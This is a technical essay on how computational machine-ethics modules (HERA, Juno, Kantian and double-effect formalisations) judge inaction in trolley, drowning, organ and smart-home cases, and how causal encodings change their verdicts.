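If the death is the only consequence in the model, all three principles permit Franz to torture the victim, because the death happens anyway. Adding both men's deeds keeps the model agent-neutral, and the utilitarian totals remain equal. The Asimovian principle now forbids Franz even to stay at home, since he could have prevented Hans's deed by committing the crime first. Only the last row, written from Franz's point of view, gives the verdict almost everyone would accept under all three principles.

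But that row is no use to Hans, who would need a scenario model with the same facts and different values. It would be better to keep the shared model's values neutral and put the agent-relative weights in a theory module. The view that people bear a special responsibility for their own conduct is part of a moral theory, and a modeller who writes it into the shared values imposes it on every other module.

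Even an agent-relative ranking cannot fully reproduce do-no-harm. Foot's tram driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. If the modeller encodes both courses as causing death and gives the driver no inactive option, do-no-harm forbids both. A consequentialist test that ranks the two outcomes permits at least one course, because the outcomes cannot each be worse than the other.

### When no option passes

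A utilitarian module with a finite list of options always permits at least one, since some option must have the highest total utility. The do-no-harm principle permits inaction whenever inaction is on the list and causes nothing. The Asimovian principle can forbid every option, as it does for a machine in the trolley case.

The machine's behavior then depends on its control program. Robohub's *Ethical robots* outlines an architecture in which a robot generates possible next actions, tests each one in an internal model and inhibits the unsafe ones. The controller chooses among the rest as usual. If the test inhibited every action, the controller would have nothing to choose from, and the robot would stay still unless the designers had added a rule for this case. In the trolley case, the five would die by default, an outcome the Asimovian principle had just forbidden.

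HERA's designers propose that a robot ask a human when principles conflict, but asking can also amount to inaction. In the planning model, pulling the lever saves the five only at time point 0, so a robot that waits for an answer at that point performs the empty action.

Designers could add a fallback rule. A rule to choose the option with the highest total would make the robot throw the switch, as the utilitarian principle would, and a rule to do nothing would make it refrain, as do-no-harm would. Either way, the Asimovian module would not affect the robot's choice in the cases where people most want guidance.

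A robot can also produce the default outcome while moving. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes an experiment with a robot that predicted the consequences of its actions and appeared to follow Asimov's first and third laws. Two other robots, standing in for humans, were heading for a hole. Elektor's *Professor Alan Winfield* reports that the robot saved one of them in some runs and occasionally both, but in several runs it went back and forth between them and saved neither.

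## How double-effect tests judge inaction

The doctrine of double effect depends on what an agent aims at and how he gets it, so a program that applies it needs the intention sets and causal tests that the utilitarian sum ignores. In the HERA version by Lindner and colleagues, an act has to meet five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral, with a utility of at least 0.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
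3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the act's direct consequences add up to more than 0.

Throwing the switch passes the double-effect test. The act has no value of its own, and the bystander intends only that the five not die, which is worth +5. To check condition 4, we set the death of the one to false by hand. The five still live, because their survival depends on the switch and not on him, so his death isn't a means to their survival. The direct consequences add up to −1 + 5 = 4.

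That last step departs slightly from the published definition of direct consequences, which leaves out negated variables such as ¬c2. Under that definition, the survival of the five would not count, so the total would be −1 and the principle would forbid throwing the switch.

### Three answers for refraining

The paper gives two answers for refraining, and its definition implies a third:

- *Not applicable.* This is the entry in the table of verdicts. Lindner and colleagues explain that refraining, as they model it, has no direct consequences, so it makes no sense to apply the principle.
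- *Permissible.* Later in the same section, they write that the principle permits refraining, because the bystander's intentions are virtuous and the bad consequences are no part of his plan.
- *Forbidden.* This follows from the conditions as written. The intention set for refraining contains only the act a2, so the bystander intends no good consequence and condition 3 fails. An empty list of direct consequences adds up to 0, which is not more than 0, so condition 5 fails as well.

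Whether the double-effect conditions apply to inaction affects what a robot may do. HERA's care robot may not lie to the elderly man, because the lie would improve his health by means of a false belief, which is bad. If the conditions also forbid refraining from the lie, the robot has no permissible option, even though it could simply be honest. Lindner and colleagues write that refraining from lying is permissible because it brings about no consequences. Elsewhere they give the same fact as their reason for not applying the principle.

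"Permissible" seems the best of the three for an option that really is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the doctrine of double effect as explaining why an act that causes serious harm may still be permissible. A harmless act needs no such explanation, and the conditions, read literally, would forbid harmless acts such as scratching one's ear. But refraining counts as harmless here only because HERA keeps the variable for refraining out of the equations.

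The appeal to virtuous intentions doesn't work either. A bystander might well leave the switch alone to spare the one person, which would make his intention set {a2, ¬c1}. HERA doesn't allow this set, because refraining doesn't influence anything he could intend.

A modeller could avoid this by rewriting the first equation as c1 := ¬a2, "the one dies unless the bystander refrains". The second equation can also be written in two ways, so there are four encodings, and each option leads to the same deaths in all four. The table assumes that the bystander intends every good consequence the rules allow him to intend, and it applies the five conditions literally.

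| Equations | Effects of throwing | Effects of refraining | Throw | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 := a1, c2 := ¬a1 (published) | one dies, five live: +4 | none: 0 | permitted | forbidden |
| c1 := a1, c2 := a2 | one dies: −1 | five die: −5 | forbidden | forbidden |
| c1 := ¬a2, c2 := ¬a1 | five live: +5 | one lives: +1 | permitted | permitted |
| c1 := ¬a2, c2 := a2 | none: 0 | one lives, five die: −4 | forbidden | forbidden |

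The utilitarian principle permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining in every row. Only c1 := ¬a2 with c2 := ¬a1 gives the double-effect verdict that Lindner and colleagues describe in prose, and in that encoding throwing the switch doesn't cause anybody's death. With c1 := ¬a2 and c2 := a2, the bystander who refrains fails only the fifth condition. This is at least a recognisable objection to him, since he spares one person while five die.

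### Letting a patient die for his organs

These gaps matter more when someone refrains from acting because he wants the harm. Foot contrasted withholding a scarce drug from one patient, so that five others can each have a fifth of the dose, with killing a man for spare parts to give other people. Double effect explains why most of us accept only the first, since only the killer aims at a death. Foot then described a similar case without a killing, in which we decide not to feed a beggar because researchers need bodies. She thought that our aiming at his death seems relevant here too.

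Suppose a doctor can give a patient a drug (a1) or withhold it (a2). Let p be "the patient dies" and q "the five others die", with the utilities from the trolley case. Two stories then differ in one equation:

- *Scarce drug*: p := ¬a1 and q := a1. The five get the drug if the patient doesn't.
- *Organs*: p := ¬a1 and q := ¬p. The five die unless the patient dies and leaves them his organs.

In both stories withholding totals −1 + 5 = 4 and giving totals 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle permits only withholding. The doctrine permits withholding in the first story but forbids it in the second, where the patient's death is the means of saving the others. Quinn argued that such choices are wrong because they presume the victim is available for one's purposes. The disagreement between the theories is real, and a multi-theory reasoner should report it.

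HERA can't distinguish the two stories because a2 appears in no equation, so the principle has to give both the same verdict. If the programmer has chosen "permissible", the double-effect module gives the same verdict as the utilitarian module in the organ case. If he has chosen "forbidden", the module rules against the doctor for the wrong reason, that he intends nothing good, when he intends to save five people.

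The literal reading fits one view of the scarce drug. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same journal, argued that a doctor wrongs nobody by giving the whole dose to the single patient or by dividing it among the five, but wrongs all of them if he leaves it unused. Let a1 be giving it to the one, a2 giving it to the five and a3 leaving it on the shelf, with p := ¬a1 and q := ¬a2. Giving it to the one has an effect worth +1 and giving it to the five has one worth +5, so both acts pass. Leaving it on the shelf has no effect, so it fails. These verdicts match Anscombe's, whereas the utilitarian principle permits only giving it to the five. The match is partly luck, because any act without effects would fail the conditions.

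In the organ story, encoding the doctor's whole plan makes the result worse. If a2 now means "withhold the drug and transplant the organs" and q := ¬(a2 ∧ p), the five die unless the doctor operates and the patient is dead. The act now causes the five to survive, and the doctor can intend their survival. It still doesn't cause the patient's death, which depends only on a1. The intended consequence is good and the direct consequences total +5. The plan meets condition 4 because HERA applies that condition to the direct consequences of the act, and the patient's death isn't one of them. The plan therefore meets all five conditions, and the principle's verdict no longer differs from utilitarianism's. The but-for test also explains why the principle permits the crew to throw the man out of the boat.

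*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) gives a version of condition 4 without this restriction. It comes from Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and applies to any bad fact, whoever caused it. The doctor fails this version because, if we set p to false, there are no organs and the five die, so the patient's death is a but-for cause of their survival. But this version would also forbid ordinary transplants. If a donor dies in a road accident and a surgeon uses his organs, the surgeon fails the test because the donor's death is a bad fact and the recipients would not have lived without it.

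A better rule would cover the bad facts that the agent either caused or could have prevented. A program can check this using the existing scenario model. The patient lives if the doctor gives him the drug, so his death counts, but the accident victim's death does not, because the surgeon cannot prevent it.

### Where zero lies

Where zero is set on the scale matters a great deal for conditions 3 and 5, which compare consequences with zero, but not for the utilitarian principle, which compares options with each other.

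HERA's trolley model gives survival a positive value, but another modeller might count only deaths and set it to 0. Throwing the switch then totals −1 and refraining −5, so the utilitarian principle still permits only throwing it, but double effect now forbids it. The bystander intends the survival of the five, which is worth 0, so he intends nothing good and condition 3 fails. The direct consequences total −1 + 0 = −1, so condition 5 fails too. A value of +1 for the survival of the five would satisfy condition 3, but the total would be 0 and condition 5 would still fail. Throwing the switch becomes permissible only at +2 or more.

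A modeller who assigns the five's survival a value of 0 treats being alive as the normal state, so the five can only become worse off, while one who assigns +5 treats their survival as a gain. Neither is mistaken about the value of a life, but their choice determines whether a rescue counts as a good effect or only as the absence of a bad one.

One remedy is to value each direct consequence by the difference it makes. On the deaths-only scale, the five surviving is 0 − (−5) = 5 better than their dying, and the one dying is 1 worse than his surviving, so the total is 4. On HERA's scale, the total is 10 − 2 = 8. If condition 3 then requires only an intended consequence that is better than its opposite, throwing the switch passes on both scales.

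### Two event-calculus versions

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) also count only deaths, at −1 each. Their trolley case has two people on the main track and one on the side track. They add the utilities of the facts an act brings about, subtract the utilities of the facts it ends, and require the result to exceed a threshold, which they set at 0.5.

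On a strict reading, this rule forbids throwing the switch. The act causes one death and ends none, because the two people it saves were never dead. Yet Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the act complies with the doctrine. Their result makes sense if the program compares what happens with and without the act, since one death instead of two is a gain of 1. They simulated both cases and calculated the benefit from the simulations.

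The run without an action is a baseline and gets no verdict. If a modeller added "refrain" as an act with no effects, its benefit would be 0, below the threshold, so the principle would forbid it.

The test for harmful means is to delete every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and check whether the good effect still follows. The two people still survive when the agent throws the switch if the man on the side track is deleted, but they don't survive without the man the agent pushes in front of the trolley, so pushing him fails the test. The test applies to any bad fact, so it could in principle detect that the doctor is using his patient's death. But a doctor who merely withholds the drug would already have failed the benefit condition, even if his reasons were innocent.

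*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) describes a program whose agent cannot do nothing. It must choose exactly one of two actions, throwing the switch or pushing an onlooker off a bridge, and the program selects the switch. If pushing were the only action available, the program would find no solution, whereas a person would conclude that he should leave the onlooker alone.

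Suppose a modeller adds "wait", again with no effects. Berreby's program would permit it, because its rules forbid an act only if it is bad in itself, uses one harm to prevent another or to reach a good end, or harms more people than it helps. The other two formalisms would not permit it, because they require an act to meet certain conditions and waiting meets none of them. So when the model gives an inactive option no effects, the verdict depends on whether the rules set conditions for forbidding an act or for permitting it. This difference also affects the verdict on acts in close cases. With one person on each track, HERA forbids throwing the switch because −1 + 1 is not more than 0, whereas Berreby's rules permit it because the act does not harm more people than it helps.

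Berreby and colleagues' rules handle innocent waiting well, but they would also permit the doctor to withhold the drug for the sake of the organs. The researchers mention that people can be responsible for failing to rescue a drowning child, but their rules can condemn an agent only for an event that occurs. With the omissions they added in 2018, withholding the drug would cause the patient's death. If the transplant followed automatically, the existing rule against using one harm to prevent another would then forbid withholding it. If a surgeon first had to decide to operate, the omission would only enable the transplant, and the rule would have to be extended to cover enabling.

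### The smart home that would not evacuate

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues used Juno to run a simulated smart home whose actions include turning on the lights and evacuating the residents. Dennis and Fisher later wrote that when there was a fire at night and the home followed the principle of double effect, it did not evacuate the residents.

In their simplified model, people can see if the lights are on or it is daytime. They leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see, and they are safe once they have left. Having the lights on is worth −1, because it uses electricity, and safety is worth +10. The home can do either thing, both or neither:

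| Option at night, during a fire | Are the residents safe? | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | 0 |
| Lights only | no | −1 |
| Evacuation attempt only | no | 0 |
| Both | yes | 9 |

A utilitarian home would do both. According to Dennis and Fisher, the double-effect home could not, because turning on the lights was a bad consequence and a means to the good one. They did not notice this when they wrote the model, and they think many people asked to approve it would have missed it too.

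The model as printed also violates condition 2, because it lists the lights being on as something the home intends. Condition 3 fails too, because the only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has no positive value.

But the other three options, including doing neither, also fail because none of them totals more than 0. The home stayed inactive because of a rule outside the principle, which makes Juno select a default called "do nothing" when it finds no permissible action. Dennis and colleagues state that every action the system performs has passed the ethical test, except this default. The home therefore did what the test would have rejected if it had applied. The proof by Dennis and colleagues that the home always evacuates in a fire covered only the utilitarian and Kantian versions.

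The conflict with utilitarianism is spurious here, because no defender of double effect would leave people in a burning house to save electricity. The doctrine is about serious harms, but the model uses the same negative numbers for harms and costs. Dennis's slides for the talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* also gave leaving the house a value of −1. With that value, the double-effect test would forbid evacuation even in daylight, because leaving would itself be a bad means to safety. The published Juno model avoids this by setting the value to 0 when there is a fire.

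Dennis and her co-authors could not agree on a remedy for the lights. She and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence, caused by the lights being on. If we set that consequence to false, the lights stay on and the residents still get out, so condition 4 has no objection, and the total is still 9. (The modeller would also have to list safety as an intended consequence to satisfy condition 3.)

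This is questionable physics, since a lamp shines only because it draws current. A later cost, such as the electricity bill, would fit better. More seriously, the same change can excuse almost anything. If we move the −1 in the care robot's case from the false belief to a further consequence, "the man has been misled", the lie passes all five conditions with a total of 4.

Foot ridiculed a similar excuse with the case of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. The explorers trapped behind him blow him up with dynamite, then claim that they wanted only to clear the exit and merely foresaw his death. She thought defenders of the doctrine of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain where to draw the line.

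Quinn's version of the doctrine offers a way to draw the distinction. He opposed any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and thereby harms them, even if the harm is unintended. The robot intends to change what the man believes, so the lie remains objectionable no matter where the modeller puts the −1. The smart home also intends to affect its residents, but only by getting them to safety, so it could turn on the lights under either encoding. To apply this version, a program needs data on whom each consequence affects. Juno's combined models already store that information, but only the Kantian module uses it.

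## How Kantian tests judge inaction

Researchers have written programs that apply two Kantian tests. One checks whether an agent uses somebody merely as a means, and the other checks whether everybody could act on the agent's maxim. The two tests can give different verdicts on a person who doesn't help.

### People as means and as ends

The test for using people merely as means comes from Kant's formula of humanity. Lindner and Bentzen's *Kantian causal agency models* keep HERA's actions, consequences, equations and options but drop the utilities and intention sets. In their place are four other parts:

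- background variables for circumstances outside the agent's control, such as an accident;
- *patients*, the people who count morally, including the agent;
- a set of goals for each action;
- an *affects* relation, which lists the actions and consequences that affect each patient, positively or negatively.

An act treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. For treating someone *as a means*, there are two definitions, both based on the but-for test:

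- *Reading 1*: the act causes something that affects the person, and this in turn causes one of the agent's goals.
- *Reading 2*: the act causes anything that affects the person.

The test permits an act if everyone the act treats as a means is also treated as an end. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be pleased to see Alice happy. Alice's happiness brings about his goal of pleasing Celia but isn't itself one of his goals, so both readings forbid the gift, although it harms nobody. If Bob also aims at Alice's happiness, both readings permit the gift.

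In the trolley case, Reading 1 permits pulling the lever, because the one man's death doesn't help save the five. Reading 2 forbids it, because pulling the lever affects him and none of the agent's goals benefits him.

### The drowning case

In Lindner and Bentzen's example of not helping, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The equation is drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue. Drowning affects Alice negatively and not drowning affects her positively. The goal of rescuing is that she not drown, and refraining has no goal. (Strictly, the definitions don't allow a negated variable such as ¬drown as a goal or in the affects relation. The example needs it in both places, so the calculations below allow it.)

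Suppose the accident has happened. Alice lives if Bob rescues her and drowns if we set "rescue" to false. Rescuing therefore causes her survival, which affects her and is Bob's goal. She counts as a means under both readings because the but-for test makes every fact a cause of itself. She also counts as an end, so both readings permit the rescue.

If Bob refrains, Alice drowns. Setting "refrain" to false doesn't save her, because "rescue" is still false. Refraining therefore causes nothing that affects anybody, and both readings permit it.

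A modeller could instead write drown := accident ∧ refrain. As in the trolley case, this changes the cause of each option's result but not the result itself. Setting "refrain" to false now saves Alice, so refraining causes her to drown. Under Reading 2, Bob therefore treats her as a means, and the test forbids refraining because it has no goal that benefits her. Reading 1 still permits refraining, because Bob has no goal that her drowning could bring about.

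If Bob rescues Alice and we set "rescue" to false, "refrain" is also false, so she still lives. The rescue no longer causes its goal, and it is permissible under both readings only because it affects nobody.

| Equation | Does rescuing cause her survival? | Does refraining cause her drowning? | Refraining under Reading 1 | Refraining under Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue | yes | no | permitted | permitted |
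| drown := accident ∧ refrain | no | yes | permitted | forbidden |

Reading 1 also depends on the equation when the agent has a use for the drowning. Sticker (2019) argues in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?* that someone who merely fails to save a child from a pond doesn't treat her as a means, because she serves none of his ends. Someone who films her struggling so that he can sell the video does treat her as a means.

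Suppose Bob's options are "rescue" and "film", and he films to get the footage, with footage := film ∧ drown. If drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue, filming doesn't cause the drowning, and Reading 1 permits filming. If drown := accident ∧ film, filming causes the drowning, which makes the footage possible, so Reading 1 forbids filming. The modeller could also make Reading 1 forbid filming with drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue by declaring that being filmed affects Alice, but then the objection would be to filming her, not to letting her drown for the footage.

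### Whether permitting Bob to refrain is Kantian

Kant's writing gives good support for permitting inaction. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he wrote that humanity could subsist if people neither contributed to one another's happiness nor took anything away from it. He called this "only a negative and not a positive agreement with humanity" as an end in itself. Leaving others alone satisfies the strict duty not to use them, and the duty to further their ends is a wide one. Reading 1 permits refraining under both equations because Bob isn't using Alice for anything, which is a reason Kant could accept. Reading 2 permits refraining under only one equation, so there the permission comes from the encoding.

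Philosophers disagree about how wide the duty to help is. Wilson (2017) contrasts Thomas Hill, who thinks we may sometimes pass up a chance to help just because we would rather do something else, with Jens Timmermann and Barbara Herman, who think the duty is wide only because it doesn't specify particular acts. Even Hill permits this only if the agent is ready to help on other occasions. Lindner and Bentzen's model covers a single choice and keeps no record of others. If Bob met a drowning person every day, the test would permit every refusal, and he could go through life without helping anybody. Kant clearly forbids adopting a principle of never helping.

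The model also cannot represent how hard a rescue is. It gives Bob the same permission whether Alice is in a shallow pond or a stormy sea, and many Kantians would object. Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, pairs the wide duty of beneficence with a narrow duty never to be indifferent to others, which makes some help obligatory. Pinheiro Walla (2015), in *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness*, holds that latitude "shrinks away" in certain circumstances. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* goes further and treats rescue as a separate, perfect duty.

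Sticker tries to reach the same result without adding a duty. Kant argues that we must help others because none of us could will a world where nobody helped us in distress. Sticker thinks this concern about being left in distress should also guide how we apply the duty, so an emergency normally takes priority over other ways of helping. A man who saved somebody last week can't use that as an excuse to leave a child in the pond, because he wouldn't accept the excuse if he were the one drowning.

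The permission is therefore a reasonable answer to whether Bob is using Alice, but a poor answer to whether he may walk away.

Reading 2 and the rewritten equation would together forbid Bob to walk away, but they would also forbid too much. Suppose Carol is drowning too, and Bob can reach only one of the women. With equations rewritten in the same way, Alice drowns if he rescues Carol or refrains, and Carol drowns if he rescues Alice or refrains. Suppose he rescues Alice. If we set that act to false, no act is true and Carol lives. Rescuing Alice therefore causes Carol's death, and none of the act's goals benefits Carol, so Reading 2 forbids it. Reading 2 forbids rescuing Carol for the same reason, and it forbids refraining because that causes both deaths. Bob has no permissible option, although Sticker notes that Kant denied that there are moral dilemmas. If we instead write the equations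 with ¬rescue for each woman, both readings permit all three options.

### Choosing the act that benefits most people

Lindner and Bentzen's own remedy is a second rule, the *meritorious principle*. Among the acts that the first test permits, the agent should choose one whose goals positively affect the most patients. The goal of rescuing benefits Alice and refraining has no goal, so Bob should rescue her. This result holds under either equation because the principle doesn't use causal information. If Alice and Carol are both drowning and the equations are written with ¬rescue, Bob may choose whom to save but may not refrain.

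They base the meritorious principle on Kant's remark that everyone should further the ends of others as far as he can. But choosing whatever benefits the most people is unusual for a Kantian rule. Herman, in *Duty and Deontology*, cites John Rawls's definition of a deontological theory as one that either doesn't define the good independently of the right or doesn't treat the right as maximising the good. The meritorious principle maximises a kind of good, within limits set by the first test, and leaves the agent latitude only when options tie. Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, read Kant less strictly. They think it is more virtuous to help more, but that we may still give priority to our own ends.

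A more practical problem is that the principle ranks options by how many people benefit, regardless of what is at stake for them. Sticker's paper gives two examples where this leads to the wrong result. In one, a woman who finds a child drowning plays a funeral dirge on her violin, because she has a duty to develop her talents. In the other, she ignores the child and goes to help a friend move a piano. Rescuing the child, practising the violin and moving the piano each benefit one person (the child, the woman herself and the friend), so she may choose freely among them. If two friends share the apartment, moving the piano benefits two people, and the principle *requires* her to let the child drown.

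Lindner and Bentzen noticed a similar tie in Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents. Making art and enjoying a lazy life both benefit him, so the principle doesn't favor either, and they left the case unsolved. Their drowning case avoids a tie only because they give refraining no goal. If Bob refrained in order to stay dry, and staying dry benefited him, refraining would tie with rescuing Alice.

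The principle also doesn't check whether an act achieves its goal. Suppose Bob can also stand on the bank and wish that Alice won't drown. Wishing causes nothing, so the first test permits it. Its goal benefits Alice, so it ties with rescuing her. A modeller could fix this by counting only goals that come true, which excludes the wish under both equations. This is better than requiring the act to cause its goal, because under the rewritten equation the rescue doesn't cause its goal either.

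Lindner and Bentzen also mention a possible second condition, to protect as many people as possible from being negatively affected by circumstances. They don't say which condition takes priority. If prevention came first, the violinist would have to save the child, and so would the woman with the piano, provided the modeller doesn't count an unmoved piano as a harm. This order would also fit Sticker's emphasis on distress. But the affects relation records only a plus or a minus, so a ruined coat would still count as much as a death.

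### Testing a maxim of never helping

Olson starts from the maxim. His test forbids a maxim if a contradiction follows when the agent wills both to act on it and to make it a universal law. His worked example of an omission is Karli, who decides to help nobody so that she has time for leisure:

For(∀x ¬Does(karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(karli))

The program also needs two background facts: everybody wills to have leisure, and nobody can live without help from somebody else. The second is true of us, Olson explains, because we all need care as infants and doctors when we are ill. The test then runs as follows:

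1. Karli wills the universal law that everyone who wills leisure helps nobody.
2. Since everybody wills leisure, she wills a world in which nobody helps anybody, including her.
3. Since nobody can live without help, she wills a world in which she isn't alive.
4. She also wills to act on her maxim in that world. This involves willing leisure, and only a living agent can will anything, so she wills that she is alive.
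5. She can't consistently will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson's logic allows omissions to be causes, but this proof never uses a causal law about an omission. The proof doesn't refer to anyone harmed by Karli's conduct, so it doesn't require the choice of equation that changed Reading 2's verdict on Bob. The verdict depends on the background facts and on how the maxim describes her conduct.

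Suppose Karli's maxim is only that she won't help Lee, so that she has time for leisure. Olson's procedure replaces a person named only in the behaviour with "somebody", so the universal law is that everyone who wills leisure leaves somebody unhelped. Everyone could still get help from someone else under this law, so the test permits the maxim. The test thus forbids Karli to refuse everybody but permits her to refuse Lee, as one would expect of an imperfect duty. This also agrees with Formosa and Sticker, who argue that Kant's universal law test rules out never helping but would permit resolving to help once in one's life.

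But the test would permit Karli to refuse even if Lee were drowning at her feet. It would also permit Rachels's Jones to leave the boy unrescued in order to inherit, because the universal law would be only that everyone who wants to inherit leaves *somebody* unrescued. If the purpose is instead "to inherit from the boy", the law becomes that anyone who wants to inherit from a person leaves that person unrescued. That law threatens Jones, who may have heirs of his own. Olson's proof that Karli may not murder a rival for a job also relies on her purpose naming the rival.

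A maxim could distinguish an easy rescue from other kinds of help if it included the agent's circumstances. Karli would then have to will that nobody rescue a drowning person even when rescue is easy, which is much harder to accept than a world where people sometimes decline to help. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022), an earlier formalisation of the universal law, includes circumstances. Olson leaves them out for now because agents could tailor them so that almost any maxim would pass.

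### Perfect and imperfect duties in the logic

Olson's logic sorts duties by the kind of contradiction in what the agent wills. A duty is perfect if violating it means willing that her behaviour both is and isn't a means to her purpose, as with a false promise. A duty is imperfect if violating it means willing both something that willing requires, such as being alive, and its opposite. His example of this second kind of violation is never helping.

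Kant draws a different line, between strict and wide duties. If a maxim violates a strict duty, we can't conceive of a world in which it is a universal law. We can conceive of such a world when the maxim violates a wide duty, but we can't will it. For example, he says that the human race could well subsist if nobody helped anybody, but a person who willed this would give up all hope of help when he needed it.

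In Olson's version, the human race couldn't subsist under a law that nobody helps anybody. Everybody wills leisure, so everybody is alive and must be getting help. The law contradicts these facts even without Karli's maxim, so the duty to help would be strict by Kant's criterion. The maxim also meets Olson's definition of violating a perfect duty, because anything follows from a contradiction. A weaker background fact, that anybody may one day need help, would be closer to Kant, but the proof would need another step to reach a contradiction.

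The same feature of the logic can make one person's omission change the verdict on another person's act. Suppose Karli wants to help Lee in order to be happy. The universal law is that everyone who wills to be happy helps somebody. If the background facts include a man who wills to be happy but helps nobody, they contradict the law. Under Olson's rule for combining the law with the facts, Karli then wills every statement and its opposite, so the test forbids her to help Lee. Olson presumably doesn't intend this, since he says that the imagined world differs from ours only in the universal law. A program would need a rule for choosing which conflicting facts to remove before it draws conclusions from the law.

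The duty that Olson derives from the ban on never helping is also problematic, because his definition of obligation reverses the behaviour but keeps the purpose. Formally, Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Herman argues that duties apply to complete actions, including their motives, and on that view this is the wrong duty. It would be safer for a multi-theory reasoner to report only that Karli may not adopt the maxim of never helping.

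Olson criticises Lindner and Bentzen for basing moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The objection is partly right, since a modeller decides which facts affect whom and can change a verdict by adding an entry. In the drowning case, though, the problem comes from the equations. Reading 2's verdict changes because they differ on what causes Alice to drown, while the affects relation records that drowning is bad for her under both. Olson's own test also relies on the modeller's descriptions. He concedes that if Karli's maxim described her murder as destroying "a collection of cells", the test might permit it.

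## Telling modelling disagreement from theoretical disagreement

When theory modules disagree about inaction, the disagreement may be one that defenders of the theories would recognise, or it may disappear when an equation is rewritten. The trolley case with five people on the main track and one on the side track is small enough to check completely.

### One trolley in four encodings

The four encodings that changed the double-effect verdicts can also change the verdicts of other theories. As before, a1 is throwing the switch and a2 is refraining, and the deaths that each option leads to do not vary between encodings.

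The encodings differ only about states the bystander can't bring about. The but-for test uses one of these states, in which he neither throws the switch nor refrains.

In the table, P means permitted and F forbidden, with the verdict on throwing first.

| | Encoding 1 | Encoding 2 | Encoding 3 | Encoding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the one | c1 := a1 | c1 := a1 | c1 := ¬a2 | c1 := ¬a2 |
| Deaths of the five | c2 := ¬a1 | c2 := a2 | c2 := ¬a1 | c2 := a2 |
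| Who dies if he does neither | the five | nobody | all six | the one |
| Utilitarian | P / F | P / F | P / F | P / F |
| Asimovian | F / F | F / F | F / F | F / F |
| Do-no-harm | F / P | F / F | P / P | P / F |
| Double effect | P / F | F / F | P / P | F / F |
| Kantian, Reading 1 | P / P | P / P | P / P | P / P |
| Kantian, Reading 2 | F / P | F / F | P / P | P / F |

Do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch if the one would live when the bystander does neither, and it forbids refraining if the five would live.

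The double-effect row repeats the earlier results, so it assumes that the bystander intends every good consequence that HERA lets him intend. The fifth condition, which requires the act's direct consequences to total more than 0, already decides every case, so dropping HERA's limit on intentions would not change any verdict.

For the Kantian rows, the goal of throwing is that the five survive, and the goal of refraining is that the one survives. Negated consequences count, as in the drowning case. Reading 2 then forbids an act if it causes something that affects a person whom none of its goals benefits. If refraining has no goal, as in Lindner and Bentzen's model, the verdict on refraining in encoding 3 changes to F, because refraining there causes the one to survive and has no goal that benefits him.

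With the goals in the table, Reading 2 agrees with do-no-harm in every encoding. The only people an act affects but is not meant to benefit are the people it harms, so both tests depend on the same causal fact. A program that ran both modules might report that two moral traditions support its verdict, even though both modules had checked the same fact.

More complicated equations also fit the story. Each death has four possible equations, which makes sixteen encodings, but none gives a new pattern of verdicts. This is because the tests that use causes depend only on who dies if the bystander does neither, and that has four possible outcomes.

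For do-no-harm, the argument that the encoding matters runs as follows:

1. The definition of do-no-harm is the same in all four encodings.
2. The options, the deaths that follow from each option and the utilities are also the same.
3. The verdict on refraining is "permitted" in encodings 1 and 3 and "forbidden" in encodings 2 and 4.
4. The module computes its verdict from its definition and the scenario model alone.
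5. The equations are the only part that differs, so they produced the change in the verdict.

The choice of encoding can change what a robot does. In encoding 1, do-no-harm and the utilitarian principle give opposite verdicts on both options, so a robot that follows the HERA proposal would stop and ask a human. In encoding 4, the two principles agree completely, and the robot would throw the switch.

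However, the argument doesn't prove that the conflict in encoding 1 is an illusion. Its second premise is only that the outcomes are the same, so a defender of do-no-harm can reply that only one of the encodings describes the causes correctly. The argument supports the weaker conclusion that the two principles disagree about the bystander *if* throwing the switch kills the one and refraining doesn't kill the five.

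In encoding 2, do-no-harm forbids both options, as the Asimovian principle does in every encoding, but the two principles forbid refraining for different reasons. The Asimovian principle forbids it because throwing the switch would save the five, whereas do-no-harm forbids it because the five would live if the bystander neither threw the switch nor refrained, which nobody could advise him to do.

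### What physics settles

One objection is that only encoding 1 describes how a switch works. If the bystander does neither, an ordinary switch set to the main track keeps the trolley on that track. In the same case, the trolley vanishes in encoding 2, runs down both tracks at once in encoding 3, and turns onto the side track by itself in encoding 4.

I think this objection succeeds for the ordinary switch. A modeller who takes "neither" to mean that nobody touches the switch should use encoding 1, and do-no-harm then conflicts with utilitarianism again.

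But suppose the switch has a spring that sends the trolley to the side track unless somebody holds the lever down, and the bystander has been holding it for an hour. Let a1 now be letting go and a2 holding on. If "neither" means that nobody is holding the lever down, the one dies, encoding 4 is correct, and do-no-harm forbids the bystander to hold on. If "neither" means that things continue as they were, the lever stays down, the five die, encoding 1 is correct, and do-no-harm forbids him to let go. Both modellers agree about the spring, the lever and the trolley, but they disagree about which default to use, and the physical facts don't determine that.

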